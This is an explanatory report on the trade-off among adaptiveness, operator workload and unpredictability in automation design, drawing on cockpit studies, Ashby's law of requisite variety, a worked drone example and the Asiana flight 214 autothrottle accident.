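# The trade-off between adaptiveness, human workload and unpredictability in automation design

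## Automation that changes during use, and who decides the change

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Most automated systems still have a human operator who instructs the machine, watches it and steps in when it fails. Conditions change during use, such as when traffic builds up or the operator tires. A designer therefore has to decide whether the machine's share of the work may also change and, if so, whether the operator or the machine controls when it changes. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined that choice since the 1970s, first mainly in aircraft cockpits and later also in the supervision of drones and ground robots.

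### Clumsy automation

The flight management system of an airliner shows what can go wrong when the division of work does not change. As Sarter and Woods (1993) describe in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, the pilots type a series of targets into a keyboard unit to define the aircraft's path. They then switch on automatic modes for lateral and vertical navigation, and the computer flies the path without further help. During cruise, when plans seldom change, this relieves the crew of much work.

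Automation can add to a flight crew's workload near the destination. Air traffic control may assign a different runway in the last minutes of the descent, and the crew must then reprogram the computer when they have the least time to do it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives this as an example of a fault described in 1988 by Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews at the University of Miami. Wiener called automation "clumsy" if it adds to the operator's mental workload when that is already high, or offers help when the operator does not need any.

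Other cockpit studies from the same period fit this description. Nelson, Byers and colleagues note in *Lessons Learned from Pilot Errors Using Automated Systems in Advanced Technology Aircraft* that cockpit automation reduces workload mainly when it is already low, such as during a long cruise, and that workload can rise when a landing clearance changes on the way into a busy airport. Wiener (1989) followed Boeing 757 crews for three years in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*. The crews were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on their workload. Wiener's evidence is pilots' opinions and experiences, which can show that crews were familiar with the problem but not how large it was.

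In static automation, designers fix the machine's share of the task in advance. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes the traditional design decision as one about "who does what", and argues that designers need to decide "who does what and when". Even if a designer gives people only the jobs they do better than machines, they may lose that advantage after long hours or under time pressure. Inagaki gives the example of an aircraft with two functions, lateral and vertical navigation. Under a permanent division of labour, the pilots always do both, the automation always does both, or each always does one. None of these designs is practical. Pilots usually handle both functions at takeoff, may hand over vertical navigation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

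A flight management system is partly static. Pilots can choose among its modes, but the crew always has to program it, however busy they are.

The alternative grew out of a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, which began at the University of Illinois in 1974. William Rouse later recalled, in passages that Inagaki quotes, that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. This led the investigators to ask why a task should belong strictly to one of the two when either could do it acceptably.

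### Levels of automation

A level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does and how much authority it has over the task. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests a single action, and at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Inagaki places an airliner's collision-avoidance system at level 4 because it tells the pilots to climb, but they have to carry out the climb themselves.

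An office photocopier offers several levels of automation. Someone who needs five copies of a ten-page document can have the machine sort and staple them, have it only sort them, or have it copy each sheet five times and then sort and staple the copies by hand. The choices differ in how long the job takes and in how long the user spends giving instructions at the touch panel, which is also part of the work.

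A single level of automation is often too coarse a description of a whole system, because a system may perform several kinds of task. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that separates four, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, the US Army's THAAD missile defence system has relatively high automation for the first three and low automation for the last, so that a person keeps control over whether an action is carried out.

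The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) records complaints that such scales lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that levels can change over time, and that without some such scale it is hard to study systematically how automation affects its users. A limit that both sides could accept matters more here, which is that a level describes what the machine does but not how it came to be doing it. A photocopier staples because the user pressed a button, while the ground-collision system in some US fighter aircraft takes over the controls when it detects an imminent crash. Both act at a high level of automation at that moment, but only the photocopier's user chose it.

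### Adaptive and adaptable systems

The usual terms for that difference, "adaptable" and "adaptive", come from Reinhard Oppermann, a researcher on human-computer interaction. *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, by Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, defines a system as adaptable if it lets users change certain parameters and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, and as adaptive if it adjusts automatically based on its assumptions about what users need. In adaptive automation, therefore, the system decides when and how to change what it does, while in adaptable automation the operator decides.

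Neither term specifies what changes. It may be the level of automation, but *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) also counts changes in the timing of tasks, the way the system communicates and the information it presents. Some phones silence themselves during calendar appointments, and a car's map may show more detail when the car moves slowly through a city. Both are adaptive, although neither takes over a task the way an autopilot does.

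*Adaptive and Adaptable Systems* (Fischer, 2023) uses AutoCorrect, the spelling feature in word processors, to explain both adaptive and adaptable automation. The adaptive part replaces "hte" with "the" as the user types, based on a dictionary and people's tendency to transpose letters. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation, the same rule changed "EHR", the abbreviation for the foundation's Education and Human Resources division, to "HER". The writer did not notice, and the applicants sent the letter with the error. The adaptable part lets the user overrule such replacements, so that "EHR" stays as typed. But the user has to notice the error, find the right menu and enter the exception, then do the same for the next abbreviation.

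Fischer's general comparison of the two approaches is similar. Adaptive systems require little or no effort from users but leave them without control, whereas users of adaptable systems keep control but must do substantial work, including learning how to make the changes.

There are also positions in between. AutoCorrect has one of them: when it detects a probable misspelling but has no clear replacement, it offers several and leaves the choice to the user. Oppermann and colleagues set out a range of five steps:

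- the system makes the change and the user has no control over it;
- the system makes the change but tells the user beforehand;
- the user selects from changes that the system suggests;
- the user asks for a change and the system's tools carry it out;
- the user initiates the change with no prompting from the system.

An early trial suggested that adaptation suits people poorly when either the system or the user controls it entirely. *Adaptively supported adaptability* (Oppermann, 1994) evaluated a spreadsheet program that could gain new menu entries, keyboard shortcuts and default settings to suit the user and the task. Users accepted these adaptations if they could control the timing and content, but making all the adaptations themselves proved too demanding. Unlike a pilot on final descent, a spreadsheet user can postpone these decisions.

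### How researchers measure workload

Workload is the mental and physical effort a person spends on a task, including the effort of instructing and watching the automation. Much of it is invisible. Wiener observes in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that automated cockpits require less physical work, which an onlooker can see, but a great deal of planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. An observer who counted a pilot's hand movements would conclude that the job had become easier, so researchers infer workload in less direct ways.

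One way to measure workload is to ask people about it with a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), on which they rate the load that a task placed on them. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot and rated their workload from 0 to 100 on a simplified version of the NASA-TLX. Such ratings are easy to collect and capture effort that an observer can't see, but they depend on people's judgement of their own state.

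Another way to measure workload is to give people a secondary task alongside the main one. If the main task takes most of their attention, they do worse on the secondary task, which indicates that they had little capacity to spare. David Kaber and Jennifer Riley used this technique in 1999 with people who were acquiring targets on a screen. Its weakness is that the secondary task adds work. For soldiers in the field, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest using minor tasks that are already part of the job.

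Researchers can also estimate workload from the body, because mental effort tends to widen the pupils and make the interval between heartbeats vary less. Brian Hilburn and colleagues used both signs in 1997 with military air traffic controllers. Such measures respond faster than measures of task performance, which may take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change. Speed matters because an adaptive system may use the same measurements as a trigger, the event or reading that makes it change its behaviour. As of 2007, however, nobody had reliably shown that the bodily measures would work in rough field conditions.

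Operators may perform badly when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much, so designers who adjust automation to workload usually aim for a moderate level.

### Three meanings of unpredictability

An operator who calls a system unpredictable may mean that it changes at unexpected times, that it does unexpected things after it changes, or that it sometimes gets things wrong. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not help with the others.

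Wiener had found that roughly 55 percent of pilots with more than a year's experience on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. To identify these surprises, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. The replies included 28 reports of the flight management system changing modes without a command from the crew. The pilots did not know when these changes would happen. Most often, the system had left the mode that holds a chosen rate of climb or descent because the airspeed had strayed outside its target range. The aircraft's vertical speed could then change dramatically without anyone having touched the controls.

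In another 25 reports, the pilots had chosen to use vertical navigation and when to switch it on. They could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate what it would do to stay on that path. In one incident, the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have started descending. Air traffic control had earlier told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, but they had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, the airspeed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. Once they started the descent, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its path.

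Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and the questionnaire asked for surprises, so the counts show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often they occur in flight. The replies also show that a system can follow its rules exactly and still be unpredictable to the person in charge of it. Fischer describes a similar problem in a rented car, where the navigation system kept advising the driver to leave the freeway at every exit. The rental agent later explained that a previous customer, who would have expected this advice, had selected an option to avoid freeways.

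Knowing an automated system's rules better does not remove random error. In a battlefield simulation by Ericka Rovira and colleagues, described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, a decision aid recommended which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit, and its recommendations were correct either 80 or 60 percent of the time. An operator who knows the rate still does not know which recommendations will be wrong. When the aid was wrong, participants' decisions became much less accurate. The drop was larger with the 80 percent aid, probably because its errors were rare enough for people to stop looking for them.

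Who decides on a change most directly affects whether the operator knows when it will come. It has less effect on whether the operator knows what will follow. The pilots who had selected vertical navigation themselves, for example, still did not foresee what it would do. Who decides does not directly affect random error, which can occur in static, adaptive and adaptable automation.

In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman described a trade-off in systems that adapt to their circumstances. If the system decides when and how to change, its operator is less able to predict what it will do. Leaving those decisions to the operator makes the system more predictable but gives the operator more work.

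## Why less work and full predictability may not be attainable together

In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) wanted people to be able to instruct drones much as a supervisor instructs a human subordinate. They reviewed the problems of static and adaptive automation and proposed an adaptable design instead. Parasuraman restated the trade-off the same year in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, written with Michael Barnes and Keryl Cosenzo of the US Army Research Laboratory. They describe "a tradeoff between increased unpredictability versus increased workload".

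Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that users might not be able to predict what a truly adaptive system would do. Automation can already weaken situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, because the operator no longer does the task. Automation that starts unexpectedly might weaken it further.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo are cautious about both halves of the trade-off. They write that unpredictability will "presumably" be lower if the user rather than the system switches the automation on. They also mention several simulation studies in which adaptive automation did not harm situation awareness, although they doubt whether that would hold in practice. Their own experiment compared manual control, static automation and adaptive automation, but participants did not decide when to switch the automation on in any condition. They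 therefore expected the trade-off based on reasoning but had not measured it.

A designer can avoid both workload and unpredictability by building a machine that never adapts. A desk fan with one speed needs no attention once it is on and never surprises anyone, but it blows just as hard on a cool evening as on a hot afternoon. The trade-off therefore includes adaptiveness as well as workload and unpredictability.

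### Holding one quantity constant

For a system to fit more situations without giving the operator more work, it has to detect those situations itself. One simple method is to have a critical event trigger the change. For example, an aircraft's air-defence system might activate all its defensive measures at the start of a particular kind of weapon delivery. The crew can learn that rule before the mission. But the rule does not depend on how well they are coping, so the system may help when they do not need it or fail to help when they do.

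A system that measures the operator's performance can match its help more closely to what the operator needs. In the drone and ground-robot experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants also watched a map for icons that changed. In the adaptive condition, if they had detected fewer than half of the changes, an automated aid began to identify targets for them without being asked. But to predict when the aid would start, they would have needed to know how many changes they had missed, and they could not count changes they had not noticed.

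The designer may instead want more adaptiveness with no loss of predictability. The operator then has to specify what the system should do in each additional situation, or approve each change. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) describes how this work grows. A short command is quick to give, but more detailed instructions take more time and effort. Reviewing or negotiating a plan takes longer still, although the supervisor then understands better what the subordinate will do. At the extreme, instructing becomes programming, and the person has to foresee every contingency and every way the plan might fail.

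The remaining possibility is to reduce the operator's workload without changing the system's range of behaviour. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of a subordinate who arranges a business trip. The traveller may say only that they need to be in Los Angeles on Monday, or may specify the booking website, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. They may insist on approving every decision over $100, or may let the subordinate make decisions worth $5,000. The subordinate can arrange the same trips in all these cases. The short instruction and the higher limit save the traveller time, but leave them knowing less about the trip in advance.

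Miller concludes that delegation saves no work unless the subordinate receives some authority to decide. This authority can range from having to wait for approval to not having to report at all, much like Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation. Each increase in authority saves the supervisor some work but also removes a chance to find out what the subordinate is doing.

Miller had made a similar argument in a 2005 paper with Funk, Goldman, Meisner and Wu on adaptive and adaptable interfaces. Miller and Dorneich's *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (2006) summarises that paper as claiming that some "loss of control" is inevitable if automation is to save work, but that some ways of handling it are better than others.

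However, losing control of a decision is different from being unable to predict it. A traveller who lets someone else choose the flight can still predict the choice if that person always books the cheapest one. The traveller gives up some control by handing over the decision, but whether they also give up predictability depends on how much the decision varies with facts they do not have.

### The law of requisite variety

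A more general argument for the trade-off starts from the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Ashby was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves. Variety means the number of different states something can be in or actions it can take. Under this law, a regulator, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, needs enough variety in its responses to deal with the variety of the disturbances it meets.

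*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives the example of a system with ten states, whose controller must be able to respond appropriately to each one. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) describes a regulator with only three responses for four possible disturbances, which leaves one disturbance without a separate response.

The law can also describe outcomes. According to *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022), the smallest achievable variety of outcomes falls only if the variety of the regulator's responses rises. For example, if there are eight situations and no response has the same result in two of them, a regulator with a single response produces eight outcomes. With two responses, it can reduce the outcomes to four at best. With eight, it may be able to reduce them to the one its designer wanted.

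*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and applies Ashby's law to the latter, so having many functions is not enough to satisfy the law. A drone that can perform eight manoeuvres but always performs the same one copes no better than a drone with one manoeuvre. A system that copes with many situations therefore has to act differently in them, which makes it harder to predict for anyone who does not know which situation it is in.

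Ashby's law covers only a regulator and its surroundings, but a later theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant helps explain why the operator's workload should rise. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which applies these ideas to the oversight of AI agents in companies, summarises the theorem as requiring every good regulator of a system to contain a model of that system. An operator who has to correct an automated system acts as its regulator, and so needs a mental model of what it will do. If the system responds to changing facts, the operator has to keep up with those facts too.

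People can take in only a limited amount of information. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ashby's argument that a person's intelligence cannot exceed "his capacity as a transducer", roughly the ability to turn incoming information into suitable action. An operator who tries to follow everything a highly adaptive system responds to will use up some of that capacity, which the automation was partly meant to spare.

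### A drone with eight responses

An example invented for this report illustrates the argument with numbers. A delivery drone responds to three facts: whether the wind is strong or light, whether the battery is high or low, and whether the landing site is clear or blocked. These make eight equally likely situations, and the drone has a different response to each. Its operator knows all eight rules but does not know the current facts.

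Before checking anything, the operator has a one-in-eight chance of guessing what the drone will do. In information theory, this is three bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no answers would identify one response out of eight. Checking the wind indicator removes one bit and leaves four possible responses. If the operator also checks the battery and the landing site, no uncertainty remains, but the operator has then gathered every fact that the drone's sensors were meant to gather.

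A simpler drone has two responses: it flies on in light wind and turns back in strong wind. Its operator can predict its response by checking only the wind. However, the drone will also fly on with a low battery or towards a blocked landing site. A drone with four responses, which accounts for the wind and the battery but not the landing site, falls between this drone and the more complex one.

| Number of responses | Situations that share each response | Uncertainty before any check | Checks needed for certainty | Possible responses after one check |
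|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 bits | 3 | 4 |

The more adaptive a drone is, the more checks an operator needs to be certain what it will do. If the operator has time for only one check, a more adaptive drone is therefore less predictable. For a drone with eight responses, each check the operator skips doubles the number of responses that remain possible.

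These results depend on the assumption that all eight situations are equally likely, which makes prediction as hard as possible. If instead one situation occurs 93 times in 100 and each of the other seven occurs once in 100, the average uncertainty falls from 3 bits to about 0.6. If an indicator shows whether the situation is the usual one, an operator who checks it first and chooses any further checks well needs only about 1.2 checks on average. An operator who checks nothing and always expects the usual response will be right 93 percent of the time. But all the errors will occur in the rare situations, where a wrong expectation may do the most harm.

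The operator may also know the relevant facts already. A driver with automatic windscreen wipers can see the rain and needs no extra effort to predict that the wipers will start. The argument is much stronger for a system that acts on information its operator does not have, such as a path calculated by a flight computer that the pilots cannot picture.

A drone could also display its next response, and the operator could read that instead of checking three indicators. The operator would not have to repeat the drone's sensing, but would still have to look at the display and trust it. The display also could not show the response to a situation the drone had not yet encountered, unless the drone could forecast that situation.

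### Predicting outcomes instead of actions

The argument so far has been about predicting a system's actions, but operators often care more about the outcome. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the heating on and off. The people in the room cannot predict whether the boiler will be running in ten minutes, and they have no reason to care as long as the temperature stays the same.

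Ashby's law supports this objection to the trade-off. A regulator varies its responses to keep the outcome steady. Suppose that all eight of the delivery drone's responses end with an undamaged drone and a delivered parcel, even if some parcels arrive late. Before any check, the operator has three bits of uncertainty about the drone's next action but is certain that the parcel will arrive. An operator of the two-response drone who checks the wind knows that the drone will fly on, but not whether it will run out of power or find the landing site blocked. If the operator needs to predict outcomes rather than actions, the more adaptive drone is more predictable and requires fewer checks.

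Miller describes a similar case from American football. In a "Hail Mary" pass, many players run as far down the field as possible, and the quarterback can throw the ball to any of them. Their routes can vary endlessly. The captain who calls the play cannot predict the routes or the receiver but knows what the team is trying to do and roughly how.

*Special Operations Forces* points to a gap in the theory that may explain why this works. The law of requisite variety does not account for scale, although a system may face disturbances at several scales at once. A captain can direct the play as a whole while each player deals with the nearest opponent. Similarly, an operator may be able to supervise a drone's deliveries without following each turn it makes.

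Such an operator still needs to know when something has gone wrong. Miller cites research on anaesthesiologists who supervise several subordinates during surgery. The anaesthesiologists want to review the initial plans and then hear periodic updates, and they let significant deviations interrupt other work. They do not try to predict each action. Stafford Beer, who applied Ashby's law to management, proposed something comparable for organisations. *The CASE Framework* describes his design as including a signal of severity that bypasses the management hierarchy and reaches the accountable person directly.

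Predicting the outcome is enough only if the operator would accept any way the system might reach it. Miller notes that shooting the opposing players might be an effective way to complete a Hail Mary pass. No captain has to forbid this, because the players share rules and conventions that extend far beyond football. Automated systems have some built-in equivalents, such as a drone's return to a set point if it loses its control signal. But in any moderately complex system, Miller expects explicit instructions and unstated assumptions to interact in ways that surprise people. Even if the pilots of the Boeing 737 that descended at 6,000 feet per minute had predicted that it would regain its path, the way it did so could still have alarmed them.

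The automation's actions also matter to an operator who may have to take over. People in a heated room can ignore the boiler until it breaks down, but a pilot who takes control mid-manoeuvre has to know what the automation was doing with the engines and control surfaces. Other people may also depend on these actions. An air traffic controller who has to keep two aircraft apart needs to know their paths, not just that both will eventually land.

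The objection is therefore strongest for reliable systems that an operator can safely leave to finish the task, and whose methods do not affect anyone else. The trade-off remains a concern in aircraft cockpits and in the military uses for which Miller and Parasuraman wrote, because operators there often have to intervene.

### Learning and planning ahead

The drone's operator knew all its rules by heart, but a real operator has to learn them. That takes work, though it may be worthwhile over years of use. Experience can also make checking easier, because a practised operator knows which indicator to look at and when. Miller observes that supervisors learn over time what individual subordinates can do, and use that knowledge to assign tasks. If people learn about machines in the same way, predicting an adaptive system should take less work as they use it.

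Experience does not make automation fully predictable. An operator who knows the rules may still not know whether the landing site is blocked. Operators also get little practice with rare situations. In the uneven version of the drone example, the operator would meet each unusual situation only once in about 100 uses. This may be one reason why more than half of the experienced Boeing 757 pilots in Wiener's survey said the automation still surprised them. If the system learns from its user and changes its rules, some of what the operator has learned will also become outdated.

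Leaving the decision with the operator does not guarantee learning either. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 empirical studies from the previous decade. It reports that operators who could choose the level of automation tended to change it as little as possible. As a result, they did not develop a full mental model of the system. Someone who has used only two of a system's eight settings may be unable to predict how it behaves in the other six.

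Operators can also do some of the work in advance. Miller and Dorneich draw on experience with "associate systems", software that the US military began developing in the 1980s to help pilots by adapting displays and taking some actions itself. Pilots usually authorised particular behaviours on the ground before a mission. In the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which the US Army tested in a modified Apache helicopter, pilots could also guide the software in flight, for example by indicating that they did not intend to attack and did not want help attacking.

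Authorising behaviours in advance may not reduce the total work, but unlike clumsy automation, it moves some of it to a time when the pilot is less busy. However, a pilot cannot authorise a response to a situation that nobody has anticipated, and by the middle of a long mission may not remember everything the system has permission to do.

### A trade-off is weaker than an impossibility

Even where the argument holds, a designer may still be able to reduce both workload and unpredictability. The trade-off applies only when the designer is already using a given technology as well as possible. Reducing either one then increases the other or makes the system less adaptive. Many real systems are not that well designed. If pilots could enter a new runway with half as many keystrokes, they would have less work and the aircraft would be no less predictable. A clear signal whenever the flight management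 system changed modes by itself would make the aircraft more predictable and take little of the crew's attention.

Better technology may also change what the best available design can achieve. Miller examined this possibility in a 2012 analysis of robot swarms. Despite the trade-off, Miller and Parasuraman proposed an interface for delegating tasks to drones. They expected it to improve performance while keeping the operator's workload "manageable", a more modest goal than eliminating that workload.

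Experiments only partly support the simplest version of the trade-off, in which operators have more work whenever they control the changes. According to Saghafian and colleagues, a 2013 study by Sauer and colleagues, which relied on operators' own ratings, found lower workload when operators controlled the level of automation than when the system did. A 2018 study by Park and colleagues, which used both ratings and objective measures, found that adaptive automation reduced workload more than adaptable automation did.

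The three-way version of the trade-off could explain Sauer and colleagues' result. Operators who seldom change the level of automation have little extra work because they make few decisions, but the system also adapts less to its circumstances. Consistent with this, overall performance in the study was better when the system was in control. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not set out to test it, and a trade-off among three quantities can easily fit almost any result if researchers measure only two of them.

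A proper test would measure adaptiveness, workload and unpredictability in the same experiment. The main measures Saghafian and colleagues list include muscle and brain activity, task performance, and ratings of workload, acceptance and perceived control. Some of the studies also assessed situation awareness, which includes anticipating what will happen next. Researchers could measure unpredictability more directly by pausing the task, asking operators what the system is about to do, and counting how often they are right.

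## The case for keeping automation fixed and predictable

A designer can choose not to build an adaptive system if it would either give the operator extra work or leave the operator unable to predict what it will do. Several researchers who studied people's trouble with automation leaned toward this choice. They accepted that machines should do much of the work, but wanted a busy person to be able to predict them, even if the machines could then handle fewer situations.

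### The warning from Billings and Woods

In a 1994 chapter, *Concerns about Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Charles Billings and David Woods warned about unpredictable behaviour. Such behaviour also affects workload, because an operator who cannot tell when a system will step in has to keep watching it. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* raises the possibility that automation meant to reduce workload will increase it. An adaptive system might then be less predictable than a static one without saving any effort.

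Even aircraft automation that did not adapt to pilots caused them problems. In *Aviation Automation* (1997), Billings traced the main ones to the automation's complexity, coupling (how strongly its parts affect one another), autonomy and opacity. Adaptation could easily make all four worse. For example, a system that responded to a pilot's heartbeat would have more rules and act more often without instructions, using a measurement the pilot could not see.

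### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. With caps lock on, for example, a keyboard types capital letters, and someone who has not noticed will mistype a password. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that would suit one mode but is taken while the device is in another. The error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input in more than one way, so the chapter treats it as a breakdown between the two rather than as human error or machine failure.

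More modes allow a machine to suit more circumstances. But Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* (1995), argue that "this flexibility has a price". The operator has to know what each mode does, choose the right one and keep track of which one is active. Caps lock changes only when someone presses the key, but a flight computer can also change modes by itself, as the Boeing 737 pilots reported. A pilot who remembers every command may therefore still be wrong about the current mode. Sarter and Woods criticize designers who add modes without helping people to follow them, rather than flexibility itself.

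When automation does something its operator did not expect, researchers call it an automation surprise. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* names two main causes: the operator has a wrong or incomplete understanding of how the system works, or lacks information about its current state. These causes need different remedies, because training can correct a pilot's understanding of the system but can't show which mode is active.

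### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The pilots were experienced. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), the captain at the controls had 9,684 flight hours, but only 33.5 in the 777, and was still training on the type. The instructor had more than 3,200 hours in the 777 but was instructing on a flight for the first time. A first officer watched from a third seat.

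The autothrottle, which moves the levers that control engine thrust, was central to the accident. In speed mode, it adjusts thrust to maintain the airspeed the pilots have chosen. In thrust mode, it supplies the thrust for a climb or descent, while the autopilot controls airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. In hold mode, it leaves the levers in place and does not control airspeed.

Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reproduces the official timeline. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. The captain had set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. To descend faster, he selected "flight level change" mode, which takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. But the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the automation began to command a climb. The nose rose slightly and the thrust levers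 moved forward.

The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the levers back to idle. That stopped the climb, but overriding the levers also put the autothrottle into hold mode. "HOLD" appeared in green on both pilots' displays, with a box around it for ten seconds. None of the three pilots remembered seeing it.

The crew could still have restored the airspeed control without knowing they had lost it. Asiana's pilots had an informal routine for visual approaches, in which they switched off both flight directors, the displays that guide a pilot's steering, and then switched one back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off together would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, but the instructor switched off only the captain's.

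| Seconds before impact | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1,300 feet | 165 knots | The crew set a target speed of 137 knots |
| 35 | 500 feet | 137 knots | The aircraft reached the target speed with its engines idling |
| 19 | 219 feet | 122 knots | The approach lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was far too low |
| 11 | 124 feet | 114 knots | A caution alert sounded |
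| 7 | about 90 feet | about 110 knots | The instructor pushed the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | 39 feet | 103 knots | The airspeed reached its lowest point |

At 500 feet, the airspeed was exactly right, which made the approach look better than it was. The captain expected the autothrottle to add thrust to hold that speed. The captain told investigators that the autothrottle always worked while it was on, and that it would resume control once a pilot released the levers.

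That belief had some basis. Cox, who investigated the accident for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the 777's autothrottle can "wake up" and engage automatically if the aircraft flies too slowly. With the flaps set for this landing, it would have done so at about 124 knots, which the aircraft reached roughly 20 seconds before the impact. But the feature does not work when the autothrottle is connected and in hold mode, even though, as an article from Informa Markets points out, it does work when the autothrottle is disconnected.

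Other experts had also misunderstood this. In 2010, a US Federal Aviation Administration test pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was alarmed when the autothrottle of a Boeing 787, which uses essentially the same logic, did not maintain speed in the same circumstances. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals but not to the 777's. A simulator instructor who had trained Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 learned of the exception only in 2012. Asiana's chief 777 pilot and several of its instructors did know about it, so pilots could learn the rule, but experience in the aircraft did not guarantee that they had.

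### What the accident implies for adaptive systems

Asiana 214 is good evidence that automation whose behaviour depends on context can mislead trained experts. The captain requested a descent, but the automation began a climb because of an altitude set earlier for another purpose. The captain's correction then switched off the protection the captain was relying on. Both causes of automation surprise were present, since the captain misunderstood the automation's rules and nobody noticed the mode on the display.

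The evidence is weaker on how much the mode logic contributed. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of airspeed and their late decision to abandon the landing among the probable causes. Its contributing factors include the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in manuals and training, along with fatigue and poor coordination. The day was clear and the runway in full view. Cox believes the crew would have landed safely if they had restored normal thrust at 500 feet. *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that Asiana blamed the design, but also that 777s had used automatic throttles for 18 years. A single accident cannot show how often the same logic confused crews who then recovered, or how often automatic speed control prevented an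 accident.

The changes that led to hold mode followed from the captain's own actions, under rules that Boeing had fixed in advance. The aircraft did not measure the crew's workload or detect their fatigue, so any lesson for adaptive automation is an inference. Three pilots lost track of a system that was responding to their own commands, and they would probably find it harder to follow one that also responded to estimates of their mental state. However, a designer could give such a system a much clearer display.

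The accident, like the Boeing 737 pilots' reports, suggests that fixed automation is not necessarily predictable, since the autothrottle's rules never changed. Pilots need a small number of rules and a clear view of which one applies. The NTSB therefore called for a simpler design as well as better training.

A simpler design would have meant more work for pilots, however. Cox explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle whenever they wanted to adjust thrust briefly. Boeing introduced hold mode so that they could just move the levers. This saved pilots a step and gave them more flexibility, but it also added another exception for them to remember.

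### Shneiderman's alternative to software agents

Ben Shneiderman, who led human-computer interaction research at the University of Maryland, wanted ordinary software to be predictable too. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records two debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who favoured programs that act on a user's behalf.

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, act in small, reversible steps, and see the result within about a tenth of a second. One example, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Moving a slider for length removed the films that were too long. Users did not have to predict much, because they saw the effect of each action immediately and could easily undo mistakes. A pilot close to the ground cannot undo a mistake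 as easily, so prediction matters more in a cockpit.

Shneiderman also doubted that a designer could anticipate everything a person might notice. A similar display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. The researchers noticed odd lines of dots that the software had not been programmed to detect, and first took them for a fault in the program. The dots were people arrested for drug possession in one county on the same day.

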